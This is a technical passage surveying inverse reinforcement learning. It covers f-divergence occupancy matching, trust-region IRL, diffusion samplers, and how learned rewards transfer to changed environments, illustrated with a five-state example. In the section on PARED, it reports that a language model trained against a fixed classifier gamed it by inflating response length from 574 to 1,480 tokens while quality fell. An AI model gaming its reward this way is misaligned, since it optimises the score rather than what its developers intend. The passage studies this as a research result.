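Here ρ_E is the demonstrator's occupancy, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the forward KL divergence, which is large when the learner misses states that the demonstrator visits. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives the reverse KL divergence, which is large when the learner visits states that the demonstrator avoids.

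The next step is to work out how the learner's occupancy responds to the reward. Let N(s) be the number of visits to s in one trajectory. If the reward of some state z rises slightly, the occupancy of s changes at the rate

cov(N(s), N(z)) / (λT).

The covariance is positive if trajectories that visit z more than usual also tend to visit s more than usual. Combining this with the derivative of the divergence gives the reward gradient, which is the main theorem of the paper. For a reward with one free number per state, it is

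∂D_f/∂r(z) = (1/(λT)) cov(Σₜ h(u(sₜ)), N(z)), where h(u) = f(u) − u f′(u).

For the forward KL divergence, h(u) is −u, so gradient descent raises the reward of states on trajectories that pass through places the learner visits too rarely.

In a two-step version of the five-state example, the demonstrator goes to L and stays, so ρ_E is 1 in L. With zero reward, the learner goes to L half the time and to R the other half. From R, it is equally likely to stay or move to G, so its occupancies are 0.5 in L, 0.375 in R and 0.125 in G. With λ = 1 and the forward KL divergence, the gradient is −1 for L, 0.75 for R and 0.25 for G. A descent step therefore raises the reward of L and lowers the other two, R three times as much as G. R's reward falls further only because the learner spent more time there, since the demonstrator's data don't distinguish R from G.

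The theorem assumes that a trajectory's probability is proportional to its probability under the environment's transitions times exp(total reward/λ). This is correct when transitions are deterministic. When they are random, the formula makes action a more likely to lead to J if the reward in J is high, but no policy can change where an action leads.

The algorithm alternates between training a noisy policy on the current reward and updating the reward with this gradient. A classifier estimates the ratio u from samples of states. Instead of collecting demonstrations, a user can write down the desired occupancy, for example one concentrated around a goal.

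Learning is slow when the learner starts far from the demonstrations. If none of its trajectories reaches a demonstrated state, u is zero in every state it visits. For the forward KL divergence, h is then zero too, so the estimated gradient vanishes. Ni and colleagues therefore calculate the covariance over an equal mixture of the learner's and demonstrator's trajectories. This biases the gradient until the two distributions match.

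They tested the method on simulated robots with a single demonstrated trajectory. The table gives average returns as a share of the demonstrator's:

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL with forward KL | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| f-MAX, a classifier-based method | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

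f-IRL's advantage over maximum-entropy IRL is large only on the ant. With 16 trajectories the advantage shrinks, with f-IRL scoring 0.84 and maximum-entropy IRL 0.81. Each figure is an average of only three runs. Policies trained from scratch on the final f-IRL rewards earned between 0.82 and 1.02 times the demonstrator's return, so the rewards remained usable.

### Trust-region IRL

By 2026, researchers had found ways to keep a usable reward without retraining the policy fully after each change. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to the price-adjustment procedure and make each round cheap:

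1. Train a classifier to estimate log(d_E/d_π), the log ratio of the demonstrator's occupancy to the learner's.
2. Move the reward a fraction ε of the way towards a fixed multiple of that ratio.
3. Improve the policy on the new reward, but keep it close to the previous policy. This limit acts like a penalty of some strength κ on the divergence between the two.
4. Go back and shrink the reward step from ε to ε/(1 + κ).

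They prove that the policy from step 3 is fully optimal, with its entropy bonus, for the corrected reward from step 4. This holds because the penalty adds κ log π_old(a | s) to the reward, where π_old is the previous policy. By the identity for noisy demonstrators, log π_old equals the old reward plus value terms that don't affect which policy is best. The learner has therefore optimised a weighted average of the old and new rewards, with weights κ and 1. If κ is 4, this average is one fifth of the way from the old reward to the new one.

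Each round then improves the match between the occupancies if the estimated ratios are accurate. GAIL has no such guarantee because its policy is never optimal for the current cost. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only approximate with neural networks.

The method matched or beat all the earlier methods it was compared with on each of eight simulated robot tasks, with 20 runs per task. Its combined score was 2.4 times as high as theirs. Only two of the tasks used demonstrations without actions. In those, a humanoid robot learned to walk from about 35 motion-capture recordings and to run from about nine, with a classifier that compared pairs of successive states. The 2.4 figure covers all eight tasks, so it doesn't measure how well the method imitates from states alone.

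### Image generators and fixed data sets

State matching is also used outside robotics. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps with a neural network called a denoiser. Users must tune settings such as how much fresh noise to add during generation. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé, 2026) treats the choice of settings at each step as an action and the partly denoised image, with its noise level, as the state.

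With no demonstrator to record, Bourdrez and colleagues add noise to real images to show what the states at each noise level should look like. They choose how much weight each noise level gets in the target occupancy, then minimise an f-divergence between the policy's occupancy and this target. They use the same function h as f-IRL but adjust the policy directly, without learning a reward. They credit each choice of settings with the values of h in all the states that follow.

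On 64-pixel images from the ImageNet collection, one training run used about an eighteenth of the computation of an exhaustive search over three settings with eight values each. A coarser search, over two settings with five values each, would have used slightly less computation than the training run. Image quality was close to that of hand-tuned samplers, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Learned guidance lowered the FID score, the standard measure, from 2.07 to 2.02 on a set of small images (lower is better), but a policy that could return to noisier stages raised it from 2.60 to 3.04 on a set of faces. As expected, forward KL produced more varied images, while reverse KL produced fewer unrealistic ones.

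Some learners can't practise and have only a fixed set of recordings from other policies. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) divides the methods for these learners into two groups. One learns a substitute reward and applies offline reinforcement learning. The other estimates the ratio of the demonstrator's state occupancy to that of the data set. If a random policy collected the data in the five-state example, the ratio for the flawless demonstrator is 1 in S, 2 in L and 0 in R and G, so the learner should favour recorded steps that lead to L. If the data set lacks a state that the demonstrator visits, the ratio for that state is undefined. IOSTOM, a 2025 method in the second group, matches state transitions instead of state occupancy.

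### Outside the demonstrated states

An imitator that makes a mistake may enter states that no demonstration covers. A perfect classifier assigns D = 1 to all of these states, so GAIL's cost there is log 1 = 0, while its cost in demonstrated states is negative. This gives the learner an incentive to return to demonstrated states if it can, but no incentive to prefer one undemonstrated state to another.

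In the five-state example, an imitator that has strayed into R can't return to S or L. From then on, staying in R and moving to G both have zero cost, so the costs don't favour either, although only moving to G earns true reward. A neural-network classifier would probably give R and G slightly different costs, but the difference would come from how the network generalises, not from anything the demonstrator did.

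Optimal transport gives a signal even when the two occupancies don't overlap, because it measures how far the weight of one distribution would have to move to match the other. If the demonstrator stays at position 0 on a line, a learner at position 1 has a distance of 1 and a learner at position 10 has a distance of 10. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same for both. *FOCUS* (2026) uses optimal transport for imitation from states because it allows a softer comparison than matching points one by one. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the measure of discrepancy as the main design choice in occupancy matching. The optimal transport distance depends on how the designer defines distance between states, so it would send the imitator from R to G only if the designer had placed G closer than R to the demonstrated states.

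Finding the way back can take a lot of exploration. Suppose a route has 20 junctions with two actions at each, a wrong turn can't be undone, and the current learned reward is nonzero only at the end. A learner that starts at the beginning and acts at random reaches the end about once in a million trips (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). If it can start at the last junction on the demonstrated route, it needs at most two trips to find the right action there. It can then move its starting point back one junction at a time and learn the whole route in at most 40 trips.

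In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues proved that resetting the learner to demonstrated states can give an exponential speed-up of this kind. Resets also made training faster in their continuous control experiments. The proven speed-up is relative to the worst case, and a learner rewarded at every correct junction would need much less exploration even without resets. Resets don't require the demonstrator's actions, but they require complete states and usually a simulator. A single video frame, for example, isn't a complete state because it doesn't show how fast a robot's limbs are moving.

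Resetting a learner to demonstrated states can mislead it if it is physically unable to copy the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator crosses a narrow ledge in 20 steps, and the learner falls with probability 0.1 at each step however well it trains. The learner would get across on only 12 per cent of trips. A longer path around the ledge would be better, but the demonstrator never used it, so the resets never place the learner there. In a 2025 follow-up, *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Swamy and colleagues prove that it helps to also start the learner from states that good policies within its abilities would reach. They suggest taking these states from additional offline data.

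*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) deals with the same problem when a robot's body differs from the demonstrator's. Its method uses the robot's own experience to estimate which demonstrated transitions are feasible, and reduces the influence of the others during training.

### Matching whole responses from a language model

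*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (July 2026) compares complete responses instead of matching the occupancy of a language model's states, which are text prefixes. Its method, PARED, describes each response with eight numbers covering helpfulness, harmlessness, topics and length. A classifier learns to separate demonstrated responses from the model's own using these numbers, their squares and their products. The model then trains on the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that a response came from the demonstrator. Because every response has these features, PARED can score a response even when its wording matches no demonstration.

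The main experiment used 4,000 demonstrations and a model with three billion parameters. After ordinary training to reproduce the demonstrations, the model beat its original version in 79 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. Adding PARED raised this to 86 per cent. PARED alone reached 72 per cent, so it worked better as a supplement to direct imitation than as a replacement.

Matching only a few features also allows shortcuts. When the classifier stayed fixed during training, the model learned to write longer responses because they scored higher, and their average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Its win rate fell to 58 per cent. Retraining the classifier on the model's latest responses kept the length near 650 tokens. Despite the paper's title, another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the demonstrations in this experiment, and a third judged the comparisons.

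## Using a learned reward from a new start or in a changed environment

A reward that fits the demonstrator's occupancy can be badly wrong about states the demonstrator never visits. In the five-state example, a reward of 1 in L, 0.5 in R and 0 everywhere else fits the flawless demonstrator, because going to L beats both staying in R and moving on to G. An agent trained on this reward behaves as follows:

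| Start | What the agent does | True return | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Goes to L | 9 | 9 |
| R | Stays in R | 0 | 9.9 |
| U | Goes to L | 9 | 9.9 |

The mistake does no harm when the agent starts in S. If it starts in R, however, it stays there to collect the learned reward of 0.5 per step instead of moving on to G, so it never earns any true reward. If one trip in a hundred starts in R, the average loss is about 0.1 per trip, slightly more than the difference between the two routes from S.

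The guarantee for a fitting reward holds only under the starting distribution, transition probabilities and discount factor of the original demonstrations. Changing any of these can make the agent's return depend on states where fitting rewards disagree. Suppose the agent still starts in S, but action a now slips and leads to R one time in ten. Action a is still the best choice under both the true and the learned reward, but an agent following the learned reward stays in R after a slip, so its true return is 8.1 when it could be 8.99. Or suppose only the discount factor changes, from 0.9 to 0.95. The longer route to G is now the better choice, worth 19.86 against 19 for L, but an agent following the learned reward still goes to L.

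Older work was more optimistic. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a reward as inherently more transferable than a policy, and suggests that a learned reward probably just needs extending to any new states. Extending it is the hard part in R, where the data are consistent with opposite answers. Economists face the same difficulty because they often infer preferences to predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had long been high and varied little. Researchers estimated car owners' preferences under the old tax and used them to predict the effects of lower rates.

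### Ambiguity that remains with the full policy

Missing states cause only part of the problem. The table shows the largest loss that a fitting reward can cause in the example, first when the learner knows the full policy and then when it knows only the occupancy. Rewards depend only on the state, and the figures do not account for ties.

| Change to the task | Full policy known | Only occupancy known |
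|---|---|---|
| Start in R | 0 | 9.9 |
| Start in U | 0 | 0.9 |
| Start in S, action a slips into R one time in ten | 0 | 0.89 |
| Start in S, discount factor of 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In the first three rows, the loss comes entirely from not knowing what the demonstrator would do in R and U. In the last row, knowing the full policy doesn't help. With r_R = 0 and r_L = 1, the original policy restricts r_G to between 1 and 1.11. At the new discount factor, the agent should go to G only if r_G is above 1.05, so the original policy doesn't determine whether it should.

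Skalse and Abate prove much stronger negative results for rewards that can depend on the state, the action and the next state. They assume the learner knows the whole policy. If the transition probabilities change at all, some rewards that produce the same policy in the old environment have different optimal policies in the new one. This holds for optimal demonstrators and for both kinds of noisy demonstrator they study. They also measure how far apart two rewards are in the new environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every set of rewards that share a policy in the old environment spans the full distance of 1, even if the transitions have changed only slightly and in a single state.

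This is because the learner can infer from behaviour only the average reward of an action over its possible next states. In the example, action b in R always leads to G, so the reward for taking b in R and remaining there has no effect and could be −1,000. If b fails one time in ten in the new environment and leaves the agent in R, the expected penalty of 100 would make the agent stay in R forever. It would earn 0 from there when it could earn 9.79, even though the learner knew that the demonstrator would take b in R.

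A learned reward that contains potential shaping can become wrong when the discount factor changes. Potential shaping assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory, the additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, so they don't change how policies compare. But they cancel only if the agent uses the same γ as the shaping. If the shaping uses γ = 0.9 and the agent uses γ = 0.95, a term of −0.05Φ(s′) is left over at every step. With Φ(L) = 1,000, the agent would lose 50 for each step that ends in L. Skalse and Abate prove that no method can rule out this problem from the policy alone, unless the agent's actions never affect where it goes.

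Both constructions rely on very large rewards attached to moves. If rewards depend only on the state, as Amin and colleagues assume, the first is impossible and the second is much more limited. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, also prefer state-only rewards for transfer, because the right action for reaching a goal may differ in the new environment. State-only rewards don't help with R and G, where the demonstrations leave the rewards of whole states undetermined.

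### Why positive occupancy matters

In their 2023 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe exactly how zeros in the occupancy add to the ambiguity. Their rewards depend on the state and action, and their demonstrator maximises the reward minus a penalty on its policy, called a regulariser. The entropy bonus for noisy demonstrators is one example. In the absence of other constraints, a reward fits if it equals the sum of three parts:

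- the gradient of the penalty at the demonstrator's occupancy, which the learner can calculate;
- any potential shaping;
- any reduction in the reward of state-action pairs with zero occupancy.

If every pair has positive occupancy, the third part disappears and only shaping remains. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ensure positive occupancy with two assumptions. First, some policy gives every state and action positive occupancy, which excludes unreachable states such as U. Second, the penalty is steep, meaning that its gradient grows without limit as an occupancy approaches zero. A demonstrator with a steep penalty always gains by trying a neglected action a little more often, so it never drops an action completely and therefore visits every reachable state.

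They illustrate the difference with a single state and two actions whose rewards are 0 and 2. With an entropy penalty, the demonstrator takes the better action 88 per cent of the time, and the learner can infer from the log-odds that the rewards differ by exactly 2. With a squared penalty, which isn't steep, the demonstrator always takes the better action, so the learner can conclude only that the rewards differ by at least 1.

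Steepness is an assumption about the demonstrator and adds no data. If the demonstrator makes no mistakes, no finite reward will fit its behavior under entropy noise.

Positive occupancy in every state doesn't guarantee that a learned reward will transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a learned reward generalisable if every reward that fits the data leads to the same optimal occupancy in each new environment. They consider all small changes to the transition probabilities and any change to the limits on how much time the agent may spend in certain states. Under their assumptions, IRL generalises to all of these changes if and only if it identifies the reward up to an added constant. With unrestricted state-action rewards and more than one state, IRL can't identify the reward that precisely, because shaping leaves one free number per state.

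Restricting rewards to weighted sums of known features can solve the problem. The learner can identify the reward exactly if no non-zero combination of the features can reproduce shaping or a penalty for breaking one of the limits. One calculation of matrix ranks tests this condition. In the five-state example with U deleted and the rewards of S and L fixed, the rewards of R and G pass the test, so a noisy demonstrator's full policy determines both. If the reward of S is also unknown, the test fails, because shaping can change that reward freely.

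Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a 36-cell grid where the agent could spend at most 2 per cent of its discounted time in each of two regions. They learned rewards from the exact occupancy and then lifted the limits. When only the 20 boundary cells could have rewards, a restriction that passes the rank test, the loss was below 10⁻¹². When any cell could have one, the loss was 0.0017. Learners that ignored the limits during training had losses of 0.29 and 0.59. The noisy demonstrator visited every cell, so the experiment did not test the effect of unvisited states.

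### From exact to approximate fit

A rank test can pass without giving useful assurance on real data. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states and two demonstrators in different environments. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, actions have no effect, so every state-only reward fits. In the second, one action has a very small effect. The two environments pass the rank test of Rolland and colleagues, yet the true reward with its sign reversed fits both demonstrators almost perfectly.

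In a third environment, the agent can choose to stay in state 1, and state 0 always leads to state 1. With a random start, γ = 0.9 and no entropy bonus, the best return is 9.5. An agent with the reversed reward leaves state 1 whenever it can and gets a return of 5.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle θ between the sets of reward changes that the two environments leave undetected, apart from constants. A small angle means that the environments hide nearly the same information. If both demonstrators fall short of optimal by at most ε̂ under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

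ε̂ / (c sin²(θ/2)),

where c depends on the regulariser and the range of rewards. The learner can compute θ from the transition probabilities. In a grid with wind, the two demonstrators faced winds from different directions, and a stronger wind increased the angle. The learned rewards then transferred better to a third wind direction and to a grid with rearranged controls.

The guarantee requires every policy to have an occupancy of at least some ν_min > 0 in every state, which holds, for instance, if the agent can start anywhere. For entropy regularisation, the bound is proportional to 1/ν_min², which is a million when ν_min is 0.001. The bound also contains the factor |A|^(2+H) exp(2RH/λ), where H = 1/(1 − γ), R is the largest absolute reward and λ is the noise level. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and R = λ = 1, this factor alone is about 2 trillion. The entropy bound is therefore too large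 to certify a real system, although it describes the worst case and another regulariser avoids the exponential growth with H.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a reward learned from one demonstrator can also transfer to a sufficiently similar environment with a small loss. Their result is consistent with Skalse and Abate's because it limits the size of the rewards and allows a small error. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to environments outside the learner's list, but with an error that more demonstrations can't remove.

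Viano and colleagues study a learner who matches the demonstrator's state occupancy in an environment with different transitions. Compared with matching a demonstrator from the learner's own environment, the loss is at most

γ R d / (1 − γ)²,

where R is again the largest absolute reward, and d is the largest total difference between old and new transition probabilities for any state and action. For the slip from S to R, d is 0.2 and the bound is 19.8, more than twice the best possible return. To bring the bound below 0.9, no transition probability in the example could shift by more than about half a percentage point. Exact matching may also be impossible after a change. No policy can put 90 per cent of its weight in L if one attempt in ten to get there ends in R.

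Their robust method trains a policy against an adversary that can disturb the transitions, which can prepare an agent for slips. But the demonstrator's occupancy is zero in both R and G, so even a learner that slips into R during training has no evidence about whether to leave it.

### Choosing one reward when many fit

Anyone deploying an agent must pick one policy even though the data are consistent with several. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) groups the selection rules into best-case, worst-case and average-case, and treats margin rules as a separate heuristic. Every rule relies on an assumption about unseen states, and the example shows how much the agent's behavior can depend on that assumption.

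The simplest rule gives unseen states a default reward. With a reward of 1 in L and a default of 0, the agent is indifferent between staying in R and moving to G. Its true return from R could be anything from 0 to 9.9, depending on how the software breaks ties. The default also has to suit the scale of the other rewards. If L had a reward of −1 per step, a default of 0 would make R and G better than the demonstrator's destination, and the learned reward would no longer fit the demonstrations.

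Margin rules select the reward that most clearly separates the demonstrator from its alternatives, which here is 1 in L and −1 in both R and G. They give every unseen alternative the lowest reward the scale allows. This is a reasonable way to imitate the trip from S, but it too leaves the agent indifferent in R.

Maximum-entropy IRL ranks R above G in this example, although it looks more neutral. Training starts with all rewards at zero, so the learner acts at random. A first step of size 1 along the difference between the demonstrator's occupancy and the learner's gives L a reward of 0.45, R a reward of −0.08 and G a reward of −0.37. G gets a larger penalty than R only because a random agent ends up there more often. Further small steps can't reverse the order, since the learner would still spend more time in G than in R if their rewards became equal. An agent that maximises the learned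 reward from R therefore stays there and gets no true reward. Lazzati and Metelli count this as a best-case method, because it works in a new setting only if the chosen reward happens to be close enough to the true one.

Another option is to minimise the average loss over all fitting rewards. The expected return is linear in the reward, so this is the same as finding the best policy for the average reward. For state-only rewards spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average fitting reward is 0.50 in L, −0.26 in R and −0.21 in G. The agent now correctly moves from R to G, but only because G takes one step longer to reach, so the demonstrator's choice puts a slightly looser upper limit on G's reward.

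A prior that spreads probability evenly over rewards can also favour some policies over others. In the example, it makes going to L optimal from S with probability 0.35, staying in R with probability 0.33 and going to G with probability 0.32. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can happen in general, and they construct a prior that avoids it. They limit the values and advantages that a reward produces, instead of the reward itself, so that every deterministic policy gets an equal share of the possible rewards.

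For an optimal demonstrator, the average under their prior is 1 for the demonstrated action in a visited state and 0 for every other action there. In a state absent from the data, their algorithm gives each of the A actions 1/A, which makes sense because each action is equally likely to be the best one when the learner knows nothing. In the example, both actions in R get ½, as do both in G, so the agent is again indifferent. From U it goes to L, where it can collect 1 per step by repeating the demonstrated action. The rule therefore favors familiar states, and does so more strongly as the number of actions grows.

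Lazzati and Metelli tested the rule on 10 × 10 grids where the arrow controls worked in reverse in the new environment. In one case, the demonstrator moved right for a few steps and then stopped. The learned policy closely resembled the one whose state-action occupancy in the new grid was nearest to the demonstrator's, except that it treated all visited states as equally important. These simulations show that the rule replays demonstrated actions where it can, but not that the demonstrator would want this. For noisy demonstrators, the corresponding reward is the logarithm of the action probability, but the theorem behind this requires the demonstrator to visit every state. Lazzati and Metelli note that earlier work found this reward could lead to errors in new environments.

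A worst-case rule minimises the largest loss under any fitting reward. The rewards must be bounded, because otherwise the possible loss is infinite. With rewards between −1 and 1, committing to either plan in R could lose 18, so the rule splits the agent's discounted time between the two plans as evenly as possible. This halves the worst-case loss but gives up half of the true return. From U, going to L could lose at most 1.8, while going to G could lose 18. Under this rule, the agent therefore goes to L about 91 per cent of the time.

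| Rule | From R | True return from R | True return from U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default of 0 | Indifferent | 0 to 9.9 | 9 |
| Widest margin | Indifferent | 0 to 9.9 | 9 |
| Maximum entropy | Stays | 0 | 9 |
| Average, even spread of rewards | Goes to G | 9.9 | 9 |
| Average, Lazzati and Metelli's prior | Indifferent | 0 to 9.9 | 9 |
| Worst case | Mixes both plans | 4.95 | 9.08 |

None of the rules reliably sends the agent from U to G, because the demonstrator's choice limits how good G can be but not how bad. The agent loses little by this caution here. In R the rules disagree completely, and the occupancy gives no grounds for preferring one of them. Lazzati and Metelli favour averaging as a compromise, which is sensible if the user has no other information and can tolerate an occasional large loss. A worst-case rule is easier to defend when one bad outcome would be very harmful, although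 it can be hard to compute and depends on the limits chosen for the rewards.

### Checks before reuse

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward "disentangled" if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every transition model in a given set. A user can't test this directly without knowing the true reward, but two calculations can show where a learned reward isn't supported by the data it was learned from.

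The first check is to compute the new policy's occupancy in the new task and add up its weight outside the demonstrator's support. If the learned reward has several optimal policies, the user should check more than one, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.

The second is to compare the new policy with plausible alternatives under all rewards that fit the demonstrations. For each alternative, two linear programmes find the smallest and largest possible difference in return, subject to the inequalities that define the feasible set and to limits on the rewards. This difference is more informative than the range of returns for either policy alone, because uncertainty that affects both policies equally cancels out. If the difference can be either positive or negative, the demonstrations are not enough to determine which policy is better.

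The next table applies both checks to the reward from the start of this section, with fitting rewards limited to between −1 and 1:

| Task | Weight outside the support | Alternative | Alternative's return minus the policy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | Go through R to G | −18 to 0 |
| Start in R | 100% | Go to G | −18 to 18 |
| Start in U | 10% | Go to G | −18 to 1.8 |
| Action a slips | 9% | Go to G after a slip | −1.62 to 1.62 |
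| Discount factor of 0.95 | 0% | Go through R to G | −38 to 1.9 |

In every task except the original, at least one reward that fits the data makes the alternative better. The first check does not detect the problem when the discount factor changes, because the agent stays entirely within the support while a better route lies outside it. A small weight outside the support therefore does not prove that the reward is safe to use, and the user needs the second check as well.

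The second check requires the transition probabilities in the new task, and also those in the old task wherever they affect the feasible set. A learner without them can use the inner and outer sets of Lazzati and colleagues and treat any disagreement between the two as unresolved. Finding the worst alternative among all policies is also computationally hard in general, so in a large problem the user may have to check only a list of candidates. If a range crosses zero, a new demonstration should cover that comparison. For the first changed task in the table, one trip by the demonstrator from R would be enough.
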